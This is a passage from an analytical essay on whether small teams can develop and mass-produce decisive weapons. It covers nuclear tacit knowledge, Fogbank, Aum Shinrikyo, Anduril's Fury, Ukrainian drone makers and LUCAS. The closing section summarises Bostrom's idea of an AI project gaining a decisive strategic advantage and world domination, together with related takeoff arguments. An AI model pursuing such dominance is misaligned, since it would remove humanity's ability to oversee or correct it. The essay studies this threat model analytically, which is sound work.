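MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb-making depends on this sort of skill. They defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). If designers retired without training successors, they wrote, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat something like the original process of discovery, even with the old documents.

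Part of their evidence came from interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs could not replace judgement. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about 50 good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 in about 1976. Another designer had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft and given up.

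Factories relied on the same judgement. When a part arrived with a small scratch, somebody had to decide whether it mattered, because testing every scratched part would have cost too much. Designers at Livermore handled about 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. A team with only the drawings could measure the scratch but would not know whether it mattered.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at what happened when new groups tried to repeat the achievement. Livermore opened in 1952 with few people who had designed a bomb. It had embarrassing failures in 1953, including an explosion too weak to knock down the test tower. A third test in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore first succeeded in March 1955, and by 1956 it was beginning to earn trust as a design laboratory.

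The Soviet Union had even better reason to expect a quick result. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided that copying it was safer than relying on his own group's ideas. He asked for 70 people, and an official questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his staff had to repeat all the Americans' calculations and experiments. They tested their bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years.

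The dates that MacKenzie gives for other countries are similar or slower.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 |

South Africa, which built a weapon without testing one, took about eight years. If knowing the principles were the main obstacle, the later countries should have been quicker, because more of the physics was public by then. Britain even had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. However, only the United States was fighting a world war, and it gave the project about 1 per cent of its workforce. Several of the other countries were much poorer, and the start dates of some programmes are uncertain. The dates are consistent with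 the argument about tacit knowledge, but differences in money and urgency could also explain them.

### How strong the argument is

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged weaknesses in their case. Their interviewees had an interest in sounding irreplaceable, since some were fighting a proposed nuclear test ban that threatened their work. The interviewees had also spent their careers on very refined weapons, where small errors matter most, and a cruder weapon would need less judgement. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly once they had the material.

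The national programmes also give some evidence against the claim that beginners need experienced colleagues. Writing in the mid-1990s, MacKenzie noted that other countries' first tests all seemed to have succeeded, which would be surprising if beginners without such colleagues were bound to fail. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was a later exception because it was much weaker than planned. Livermore also failed, but it had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs to avoid copying its rival. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, so it is unclear how much of the four years it spent relearning what the Americans knew.

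Dennis makes a weaker claim, which the evidence supports better. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower": it rarely stops a determined state, but makes it fail more often, spend more and take longer. According to news reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and material in 1982. He sees little sign that this sped up Pakistan's programme.

Skill can also become less scarce with time. Dennis notes that a common method for copying DNA once depended on one gifted technician in each laboratory, and later came as a machine that anyone could learn to use. States that wanted nuclear weapons could sometimes buy equipment too, but they still needed practice using it. Iraq bought a great deal of equipment before the 1991 Gulf War and still had not made enough material for one bomb.

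Even if only the weaker claim is true, a small team is at a disadvantage, because delay and failure harm it more than they harm a state. Livermore survived three bad tests in a row because the government kept paying for more. A company would probably have lost its investors after the first.

### Fogbank

A weapons plant can lose skills it once had. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76 warhead, which arms the US Navy's submarine missiles. The government's plant at Oak Ridge made it in the 1980s and then stopped. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, needed more Fogbank when it set out to refurbish the W76 in the 2000s, but the plant had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had run it had retired or left.

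Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed, Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* reported that the agency built a new facility and tried without success to find a substitute. In 2009 GAO found that the first refurbished warhead had slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and that the agency had spent $69 million on problems making Fogbank. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

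Los Alamos later reported that the original product had depended on something in the process that its makers had not known was important. New staff unknowingly changed it when they followed the old process with modern methods. Better records would have helped only in part, since the makers could not have written down what they had never noticed.

The agency was also partly to blame, because it had foreseen the risk and planned for it but failed to carry out the plan. The Arms Control Association blamed an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to a newspaper article that treated the delay as a sign of technical decline in the laboratories. Lost knowledge and poor management can both help explain the delay, since a better-run programme would have started relearning the process earlier.

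A year and $69 million is also little to spend on recovering a lost skill. The agency still had the old documents, samples of the finished material, a secure site and people who had done similar work, none of which a newcomer would have had. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a state that wanted to make its disarmament last could let such skills erode along with the institutions that maintain them.

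### Why Aum Shinrikyo fell short

Skill also matters for groups without state backing. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. On 20 March 1995 its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). The cult's leaders had hoped to kill far more people, and their biological programme failed completely.

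Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, led the study. His team interviewed important members of the cult, some of them on death row, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* explains. One theme of the study is that education did not make up for a lack of practice. Danzig said that a biological programme needs people with "a hands-on feel" for laboratory work, as reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult's leading biologist had scientific training but lacked the experience the task required.

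The cult's organisation made this worse. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) found in *Aum Shinrikyo* that its strict hierarchy helped the programmes to begin, since a few leaders could assign money and people without asking anyone. The hierarchy then distorted the work, because leaders gave important jobs to trusted followers, kept the circle small for secrecy, and were unlikely to hear when something was not working. Fear of the police also interrupted the work, and the cult rushed the Tokyo attack because it expected a raid.

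Like Kelly Johnson's Skunk Works, the cult had much of what people admire in small teams, with quick decisions, few people, little paperwork and a leader with complete authority. But Johnson's engineers had built aircraft before, could use Lockheed's workshops, and had a customer who would know if the aircraft failed. The cult's secrecy cut it off from experienced outsiders who could have told it that it was failing.

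The cult's determination did not make up for this, because its leaders did not learn enough from each attempt. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological programme as the most extensive yet uncovered among non-state groups, and notes that the leaders kept trying despite repeated failures.

This is only one case, so it offers limited reassurance. The interviews took place years after the events, with convicted people who may have misremembered or had reasons to slant their accounts. A group with more relevant experience might have done better, and AI tools may now give novices some of the advice that the cult lacked.

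### What cleverness can and cannot shorten

A few clever people can greatly shorten the work on theory and the first design, especially once somebody else has shown that the weapon works. They can sometimes reduce the industrial task too, as Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers did when a better nose cone halved the weight of the Atlas missile. But even after hiring many of the world's best physicists, the United States had only enough uranium for one bomb in the summer of 1945. It expected to have enough for a second in January 1946, a date that depended on the output of the plants at Oak Ridge.

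Money can buy a large plant, but building it takes time and is hard to hide. US intelligence followed even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail. A group that built a large plant without a government's protection would therefore face both the expense and the risk of discovery.

Practical experience takes the longest to replace. A team can get it most quickly by hiring people who already have it, which is one reason governments worry about where former weapons scientists go to work. The team also needs the right tools, enough material to practise on, and the freedom to fail several times. Livermore had all of these and still took about three years to produce a working bomb.

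Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because the essential material is not for sale and governments guard it closely. A team that builds drones can order most of its parts from a catalogue, so it needs much less industrial plant. It still has to learn to make a thousand drones of consistent quality. Dobson and Selden never faced that problem, because their task ended with the drawings and everything after that was left to the country they were standing in for.

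## New defence firms and cheap drones: from prototype to quantity

Since about 2017, a group of new American companies has been trying to make weapons in quantity with private investors' money. Their main products are drones and the software that controls them. In Ukraine, hundreds of much smaller workshops make millions of simple drones a year. Both groups have moved weapons from prototype to production quickly, the American companies mostly by growing large and the Ukrainian workshops mostly by being numerous.

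### From 90 people to a billion-dollar factory

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying jet drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. The drones will carry extra sensors and missiles and take risks that pilots would otherwise take. Blue Force Technologies, a small aerospace firm in North Carolina, began developing one of the two types, the Fury, to play the enemy in training. Companies that offered this service mostly flew old jets, which were expensive to run and could not imitate modern threats.

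TWZ's *The Rise Of Fury* reports that Blue Force did its first work on the Fury in 2019 and 2020 with its own money and small contracts from AFWERX, an Air Force office that brings in new technology. The Air Force Research Laboratory later awarded the firm a contract with an initial value of $9 million and options to build up to four aircraft. This was enough money to mature a design, but nowhere near enough to build a fleet. Research Triangle Regional Partnership's *Anduril acquires Blue Force Technologies* reports that the weapons company Anduril bought Blue Force in September 2023, when the firm had about 90 people and its own workshops for making composite parts. Scott Bledsoe, who invented the Fury, told The Economist for *Defence upstarts Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX* that he sold because his firm was too small to "bro its way" to a big defence contract.

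Anduril was also small at first, but only in headcount. Five people founded it in 2017, according to Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors. One of them, Palmer Luckey, had sold his previous company to Facebook for $2.3 billion, and another worked for an investment firm that was looking for defence companies to back. By December 2022, investors valued Anduril at $8.5 billion, according to The Economist's *AI-wielding tech firms are giving a new shape to modern warfare*. The table shows how its resources grew as the Fury progressed.

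| Date | Stage of the Fury | What its owner had |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | First design work | Blue Force's own money and small Air Force contracts |
| September 2023 | Anduril buys Blue Force | About 90 people at Blue Force, and a buyer worth $8.5 billion |
| April 2024 | Prototype contract | Several thousand staff at Anduril |
| October 2025 | First flight | A 2025 funding round to raise $2.5 billion, at a valuation of about $28 billion |
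| June 2026 | Production contract | Sales of about $2 billion in 2025, but no profit |
| July 2026 | First aircraft from the Ohio factory | A $1 billion plant, with 4,000 jobs planned |

In January 2024 Anduril, General Atomics, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman were competing to build the Air Force's drone. That April the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes. Anduril's design, which began in a firm of 90 people, had beaten proposals from three of the largest contractors in the country. This is good evidence that a small team can compete at the design stage.

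Anduril began ground tests a year later and flew the aircraft in October 2025. It won its production contract in June 2026, 26 months after the prototype award. The company called this the fastest path from prototype to production for a fighter in more than 50 years, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Pentagon Awards Production Contracts for New Unmanned Aircraft*. General Atomics also took 26 months, so it would share any such record. The 26 months also exclude the earlier work at Blue Force. Counting from 2019, the Fury took about six years to fly and seven to reach a production contract.

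On 27 July 2026 Anduril finished the first Fury built at its new plant in Ohio. The aircraft took 126 days to build, according to AVweb. Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026) reports that the production line has the capacity to build 150 a year. The average number of aircraft in progress equals the rate of output multiplied by the time each one takes, so at 126 days each, the factory would need to work on about 52 aircraft at once (150/365 × 126) to reach that rate. Workers usually get faster with practice, and if they cut the time to 40 days, the number would fall to about 16. Anduril still has to show that it can build the aircraft repeatedly at the plant, and The Economist called its ability to raise output to anything near the level of the older contractors untested.

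### The established maker flew first

General Atomics, the company that turned Abraham Karem's drones into the Predator, flew its FQ-42 in August 2025, about 15 months after its development contract and two months before Anduril flew its own aircraft. It had a long head start. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* notes that the company has built and flown uncrewed jets since 2008. The FQ-42 also grew out of an experimental aircraft the company developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Air Data News.

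Anduril attributed its later date to wanting the Fury's own software to fly the aircraft from the first flight, without a person steering from the ground. That may well have been harder, and a two-month gap is too short to rank the companies by. Anduril was then the first to fire a missile, when a Fury launched an inert AMRAAM at a simulated target in July 2026. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* still listed the FQ-42's first live firing as a future event after a briefing on 28 September. An experienced company and a well-funded newcomer therefore seem to have moved at about the same speed when they had the same customer, requirement and starting date.

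General Atomics and Anduril have both prepared factories for more aircraft than the Air Force has so far said it will buy. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Highlights CCA Leadership at Farnborough* puts the capacity of its main plant at six a month, or 72 a year. Together with Anduril's 150, that would make 222 a year. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, which announced the June contracts, gave a plan to buy just over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. The service declined to tell Military Times what the contracts were worth or how many aircraft each company would build. The goal has since grown to 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. That would take an average of about 80 a year, well within the companies' claimed capacity, so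 if the claims are right, money will limit the size of the fleet before factory space does.

General Atomics built its earlier drones itself, but it has nevertheless started to bring in help. In October 2026 it chose Spirit Defense, which Boeing owns, to help design and build fuselages. Airforce Technology's *GA-ASI selects Spirit Defense for FQ-42 combat aircraft fuselage work* attributes the decision to a need for extra capacity and less reliance on a single source. General Atomics has made drones for 30 years, yet it still sought a larger partner when it expected orders to rise.

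How many aircraft the Air Force can afford depends on the price of each. Army Recognition reports that the programme received $891 million for fiscal year 2026, and that the Air Force asked for $1.431 billion for 2027. Two critics cited by Asia Times, Allen and Goldston, argue that the target price has risen from $3 million to between $25 million and $30 million. They worry that the Air Force is adding expensive features to an aircraft meant to be cheap and numerous, as the Army did with its Aquila drone. The $3 million baseline is doubtful, because by 2023 Air Force leaders were already speaking of a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $20 million to $28 million. But at $25 million to $30 million each, 150 aircraft would cost about $4 billion, so the concern about numbers is reasonable even if the price has not grown tenfold.

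Allen and Goldston also expect no meaningful number in service before September 2029. As of July 2026 both types were still in development. In September General Atomics delivered a new FQ-42 to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*), where an Air Force unit is already working out how to load, maintain and use the drones. Doing this during development may save the service time when it fields them. In October an F-22 pilot gave broad orders in flight to a single Fury, whose software determined how to carry them out. Neither company could have arranged that demonstration alone, because it involved people from six Air Force organisations, including a test wing and the office responsible for the F-22.

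The Air Force buys the software that flies these drones separately from the aircraft. It has put six companies in a six-year pool and is paying three of them (Anduril, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) to compete in the first of two six-month rounds. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. The government owns the technical standard that connects software and aircraft, and has already run its own software on both prototypes. This arrangement lets a small team compete for the software without owning an aircraft factory, but the team still has to convince the Air Force that its code is safe on a jet that carries missiles.

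### Paying for the gap between prototype and production

Blue Force sold itself before it reached the valley of death, which exists partly because of the budget calendar. The US government's fiscal year starts in October, and officials settle most of their budget request more than a year earlier. A company whose prototype flies well in January 2026 has probably missed the request for fiscal year 2027. The next regular chance for production money is fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, 21 months after the flight. Officials cannot simply fill the gap with research money, because Congress approves money for research and for buying weapons separately.

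A company has to keep its engineers during those months because they know how the prototype works. If a firm of 90 people spends an assumed $200,000 a year on each, including materials and rent, it needs $18 million a year, or $31.5 million for 21 months. That is three and a half times the initial value of Blue Force's research contract. The firm would also have to spend on tools and a factory before it had an order, because the Air Force is unlikely to order from a firm with no means of production.

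Large contractors fund the gap between prototype and production with profits from older weapons. New firms mostly use venture capital, which is money from investors who buy shares in many young companies and expect a few to become very valuable. Anduril used this money to start building a factory well before it had the production contract. In April 2026 it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $60 billion, 30 times its sales the year before. It will need to win much larger contracts to justify that valuation.

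Few firms can raise money on this scale. Until recently many investors avoided weapons, and The Economist's *Defence tech is blowing up Silicon Valley’s beliefs* notes that the missile start-up Castelion once could not open a bank account in Silicon Valley because of the stigma. The aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia (2026), in *April 2026 Letter*, granted that SpaceX had transformed the space business but doubted that other firms could repeat its success, because "there’s only one Musk and one SpaceX". Established contractors also still get most of the work. In 2025 the combined sales of Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman were about eight times those of Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and former technology executive, wants the newcomers' share of procurement spending to grow by a few percentage points a year from its present 1 to 2 per cent.

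Officials can also shorten the gap by choosing a different kind of contract. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the Department of Defense can pay for a prototype without following most of the usual procurement rules. If it chose the company through a competition and the prototype succeeds, it can then order production without holding a second competition. An AFWERX scheme adds larger sums to small firms' research contracts, usually alongside private investment, and Blue Force's $9 million came from it. In March 2026 the Army merged its many contracts with Anduril into one worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The Army is not committed to spending the full amount, but it can now buy from Anduril without negotiating a new contract each time.

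On 7 November 2025 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, announced a broader reform and renamed the acquisition process the Warfighting Acquisition System. He put groups of related programmes under "portfolio acquisition executives", who have more power to move money from failing programmes to ones that are doing well. The department would prefer commercial products, try to keep two suppliers for important weapons into early production, and accept a weapon that meets most of its requirement now rather than wait for a perfect one. It would also offer longer commitments to encourage companies to invest in their own factories.

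If officials can move money within a year, the reform would address the calendar problem directly. But Congress still decides the totals and usually guards its control over how departments move money around. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes Hegseth's methods of buying new technology as faster but riskier, and one way a hurried official can save time is to cut testing. The CCA programme is weak evidence that the reform works. Air Combat Command has described one of the programme's exercises as putting the new system's principles into practice, but the Air Force had chosen the companies 19 months before Hegseth's announcement, and both prototypes had already flown by then.

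None of this necessarily helps the smallest firms. Anduril has bought many of them, and Bledsoe, who sold a firm to Anduril, worries that the government is "creating a new breed of legacy primes". Someone inside one of the new companies gave The Economist an emphatic yes when asked whether it might lobby state by state, as the old contractors do.

### Test failures and what they show

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a series of problems with Anduril's products. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running the company's software stopped accepting commands and sat idle. A mechanical fault damaged a Fury's engine in a ground test that summer. In August a test of an interceptor that rams enemy drones started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon. Anduril replied that failures like these are a normal part of developing weapons, that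 it tests often to find them, and that they did not point to deeper flaws.

The reply is partly convincing. Five of the Atlas missile's first eight flights failed, and a company that never fails a test is probably not testing hard enough. The Fury still flew a few months after the engine damage. A failure on the range also does less harm than one in combat, if the engineers find and fix the cause.

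Ukrainian soldiers who used Anduril's Altius attack drones complained that the drones crashed or missed their targets and that software updates came too slowly to keep up with Russian jamming. The Journal reported that one Ukrainian service stopped using them in 2024. Anduril is a young company with a reputation for speed, but its engineers worked thousands of miles from the front. Ukrainian makers had an advantage because their customers could call them the same day.

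### How Ukraine's drone makers compete

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine had a handful of drone makers. By 2025 officials counted about 500. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that the country could make 4 million drones a year. Its defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million in 2024, about 96 per cent of them from Ukrainian companies. A capacity of 4 million averages about 8,000 drones a year for each maker, or 22 a day, though output is very uneven, with a few large producers and many workshops that make far fewer.

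Most of these drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. They carry a light explosive charge, fly up to a few tens of kilometres and cost several hundred dollars. A maker can buy the main parts from catalogues and assemble them with modest equipment. A bad batch wastes money and may get soldiers killed, but it does not take years to replace.

Russian jamming forces Ukrainian makers to keep redesigning their drones. A jammer drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, so makers move to other frequencies, and Russian units then adjust their jammers. Ukrainian makers and soldiers commonly say a new radio or piece of software is useful for a few weeks or months before Russian forces adapt. A typical American weapons programme could take that long to agree on a change to a requirement.

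The government has also given soldiers a more direct say in which drones are ordered. Under a scheme that it expanded in 2025, drone units earn points for hits that they confirm on video. They can spend the points on the models they want in an online market run by Brave1, a state body that supports defence start-ups. A maker soon loses orders if its drones stop working, and can win them with a good idea without waiting for a central office to notice it. However, because the scheme rewards hits that a camera can record, it may draw units away from useful work that earns fewer points.

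The drones do a great deal of damage even though most of them fail. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research body, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets. They also estimated that such drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. A missile maker would be in serious trouble if 70 per cent of its missiles failed, but the same failure rate matters less for a drone that costs $500. If 70 per cent fail, a unit needs an average of 3.3 drones (1/0.3) for each one that arrives. Those drones cost about $1,700 in total, and the vehicle they damage can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

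Chinese factories supplied most of the motors, cameras, batteries and circuit boards in these drones during the first years of the war, for Russia as well as Ukraine. When China tightened its export controls in 2024, makers had to pay more or buy through intermediaries. Some have since moved production home, and in March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. A Ukrainian motor may still need imported magnets, though. Even hundreds of independent companies are vulnerable to the same disruption if they all need the same part from the same country.

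Russia has sometimes led in drone warfare. In 2024 its forces were the first to make wide use of drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The pilot's commands travel along the fibre, so a jammer has no radio signal to block, and Ukrainian makers had to copy the idea. Russia also formed a specialist unit, Rubikon, which hunts Ukrainian drone pilots and their supply vehicles instead of the drones themselves. It has relied on a few big plants for long-range attack drones. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in 2025 that these plants were making about 2,700 drones of an Iranian-designed type each month. A central factory can be very effective once its managers know what to build and expect to build it for years.

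### LUCAS

SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, makes an American copy of the same Iranian drone, the Shahed. The Pentagon calls the copy the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). Hegseth looked at it in July 2025 at a display in the Pentagon's courtyard. By December American forces had a squadron of the drones in the Middle East, and eight months after the display they used them in combat against Iran, according to Reuters' *US debuts LUCAS kamikaze drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement*.

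Eight months from display to combat is very fast by American standards. However, SpektreWorks already had a working drone when that period began, and much of the design was older still. Reuters cites analysts who believe that the Shahed is itself a copy of an Israeli weapon, the Harpy, and notes a resemblance to a drone from the 1970s and 1980s. During development, the Pentagon paired LUCAS with satellite links from Viasat and SpaceX, according to two of Reuters' sources. One of them said that a start-up called Noda also supplied software to control several drones together. Like the teams behind the U-2 and Project Maven, SpektreWorks was quick partly because it could combine technology that already worked.

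Reuters puts the price of a LUCAS drone at about $35,000, while Mail.ru's *Пентагон наладит массовое производство дронов LUCAS после их успешного применения против Ирана*, which relays a Bloomberg report of March 2026, gives about $55,000 and a range of up to 750 kilometres. The two prices may cover different equipment. In the same report, Michael said the United States would mass-produce the drone, partly to replace cruise missiles that cost millions of dollars. The Pentagon judged LUCAS "indispensable" after using it in Iran, but because the Pentagon is the buyer, its judgement is weak evidence of how often the drone gets past air defences.

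The government owns the LUCAS design, so it can ask other companies to build the drone if SpektreWorks cannot make enough. Design and production normally go together, but this arrangement lets a small team design the weapon while the government finds the factories. It is less attractive to investors, who usually want a company to own what it has invented.

Robots in shipping containers may also build LUCAS drones. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Machina, a robotics company, had won a $9 million contract to prove that it can build the drones at remote sites. The contract runs for 18 months and starts with two sites in the United States, according to UA.News' *Machina receives $9M for containerized LUCAS airframe production*. Each production cell has two robotic arms that shape a metal airframe, and travels in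 two standard containers. When a half-size model proved unstable in crosswinds, the company moved the engine. Its chief executive, Ed Mehr, said the next version could take up to three months to develop.

Machina expects a cell to finish one airframe every two to five days, or 73 to 182 a year if it runs all year. Even ten cells would make fewer than 2,000 a year. Mehr put the cost of a 12-foot airframe at $15,000 to $40,000, and the upper figure is more than the price Reuters gave for the whole drone. The method's main advantage is therefore probably that a force can make airframes near the front and depend less on ships and aircraft to bring them, although it still needs deliveries of engines, electronics and explosives.

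The Pentagon is also trying to create a market for even cheaper drones. Its Drone Dominance Program has a budget of about $1 billion, and soldiers test the competing drones before the department places orders. Under a plan published in December 2025, the department would first order 30,000 drones from 12 companies at about $5,000 each. By the last round, it would order 150,000 from five companies at about $2,300 each. The department wants many companies to compete until it knows which designs work, and then to buy from fewer, larger producers.

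### One small team or hundreds

No single workshop in Ukraine outpaced Russia's arms industry or the large American contractors. As a group, the workshops adapted faster than most large organisations could, although many of them failed or fell behind.

A simple model shows why numbers help. Suppose that Russian troops bring in a new jammer, and that any one small maker has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding an answer. A single maker would need 20 months on average. A large contractor with better laboratories might have a 20 per cent chance each month and need five months. But if *n* small makers work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within a month is

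1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

For 50 makers this comes to 92 per cent, so the group is much faster than the large contractor even though each maker is much slower.

The percentages are invented, and the model overstates the group's chances because the makers are not really independent. If they all buy the same radio from the same supplier, they may all fail together. The others also have to learn of the successful answer and copy it, which takes time, and the inventor may resist. Still, the model helps explain how Ukraine could keep up with the jammers without any exceptional company.

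It also indicates that the method will work only where each attempt is cheap, because most fail, where results come quickly, and where somebody moves orders from the losers to the winners. Small drones meet these conditions well, but a jet like the Fury does not, because the Air Force could afford to take only two of its five competing designs to the flying prototype stage and must wait months or years to learn which is better. Fifty competing attempts at a nuclear missile like Sentinel would make no sense.

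The Ukrainian workshops also relied on a large sponsor. The state and its foreign supporters paid for most of the drones, and the army supplied pilots, explosives and continuous testing in combat. An American start-up with equally good engineers can still lack all of this support.

### What cheap drones do not replace

Michael told The Economist that the Pentagon should avoid using a $1 million missile on a $50,000 drone. A defender who does so spends 20 times as much as the attacker. This is a strong argument for buying cheap drones and cheap ways to stop them, but it doesn't show that they can do the work of expensive weapons. The Economist also reports a worry that the Pentagon's enthusiasm could lead it to neglect traditional weapons, which it would need in a war with China because they can travel long distances and get through advanced defences.

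Distance is the most obvious difficulty. Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, well over three times the reported range of LUCAS. American forces would have to launch the drones from ships or islands much nearer to China, within range of Chinese missiles. Small quadcopters would be useful only to troops already on Taiwan.

Warhead size matters too. LUCAS carries about 40 pounds, while a Tomahawk, the US Navy's main cruise missile, carries about 1,000 pounds and costs roughly $2 million. Delivering the same weight would take 25 drones, at a cost of $875,000 to $1.4 million depending on which price is right. If defences shot down half the drones, the force would need to launch 50, for $1.75 million to $2.75 million, and most or all of the saving would be gone. Twenty-five small explosions also cannot break open a deep bunker as one large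 one might. The drones are much better value against radars, fuel tanks and parked aircraft, where a small warhead is enough.

While making millions of drones, Ukraine has kept asking its allies for Patriot missiles, because almost nothing else in its arsenal can reliably stop a ballistic missile. Its soldiers still depend on artillery, which can fire in weather that grounds a quadcopter. Watling and Reynolds found that drones worked best alongside artillery, since each makes it harder for an enemy to hide from or escape the other.

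Cheaper long-range weapons may narrow the gap. The Ukrainian company Fire Point, which started with attack drones, has developed a large cruise missile called the Flamingo and claims a range of 3,000 kilometres. In August 2025 it said it was making about one a day and hoped to reach seven a day by October. Ukraine has fired the missile at Russia, but outsiders cannot easily check how many the company has made or how many reached their targets. Moving from drones to missiles has also given Fire Point problems that the workshops mostly avoid. It needs many jet engines and large warheads, and it needs large factories, which are easier for Russia to find and bomb.

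## From a better weapon to a decisive lead

A small team that has solved its production problems still needs more than a better weapon to gain a decisive lead. It also needs enough weapons, a way to get them to their targets, and trained people who will use them when ordered. It must keep its rivals from preparing before the first use, and after that the rivals must be unable to copy or counter the weapon before it has achieved its purpose.

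### How a good weapon falls short

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released a cloud of chlorine gas, surprising the defenders, who gave way along about four miles of front. The German commanders had treated the attack as a trial and had few reserves to send through the gap, and Germany gained only a few miles of ground. Allied soldiers were wearing improvised masks within days, and Germany's lead ended after five months, when the British army used chlorine at Loos on 25 September.

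Better weapons may also fail to make up for a lack of numbers. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle in which every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon. In this model, a force's strength is *q* × *n*², where *n* is the number of weapons and *q* is how effective each one is. A team with 50 weapons would need each to be (1,000/50)² = 400 times as effective to match a state with 1,000. If the fighting breaks up into separate duels, strength is *q* × *n* and 20 times is enough. Real battles rarely fit either version, and the model is no use for a weapon that can destroy a city in one shot.

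A lead that wins battles may still not achieve what its holder wanted. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article on American weapons policy, credits precision weapons, stealth aircraft and communications networks with the rapid defeat of Iraq's forces in 1991 and 2003. These technologies did not give the United States control of Iraq after 2003, when insurgents kept fighting with much simpler weapons. Governing a country takes large numbers of people who follow orders. However, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues that AI systems could replace many of them.

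### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of a decisive lead in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. In chapter 5 he asked whether a single project could gain one, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary for a reading group.

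His answer depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. In the past races he compared, including bombs and space projects, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Well-known Cold War dates mostly fit that range.

| Race | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 (a partial version) or November 1955 | 9 or 37 months |
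| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |

The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. If a weapon's quality doubles every ten years, a developer six months ahead has a weapon about 3.5 per cent better than its rival's. If quality doubles every month, the weapon is 64 times as good (2⁶). Bostrom therefore thought an ordinary lead would probably be decisive if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, but not if the change took decades. If it took months or years, the result could go either way. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead could be decisive even if progress was gradual, but he later wrote that his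 argument contained a big mistake.

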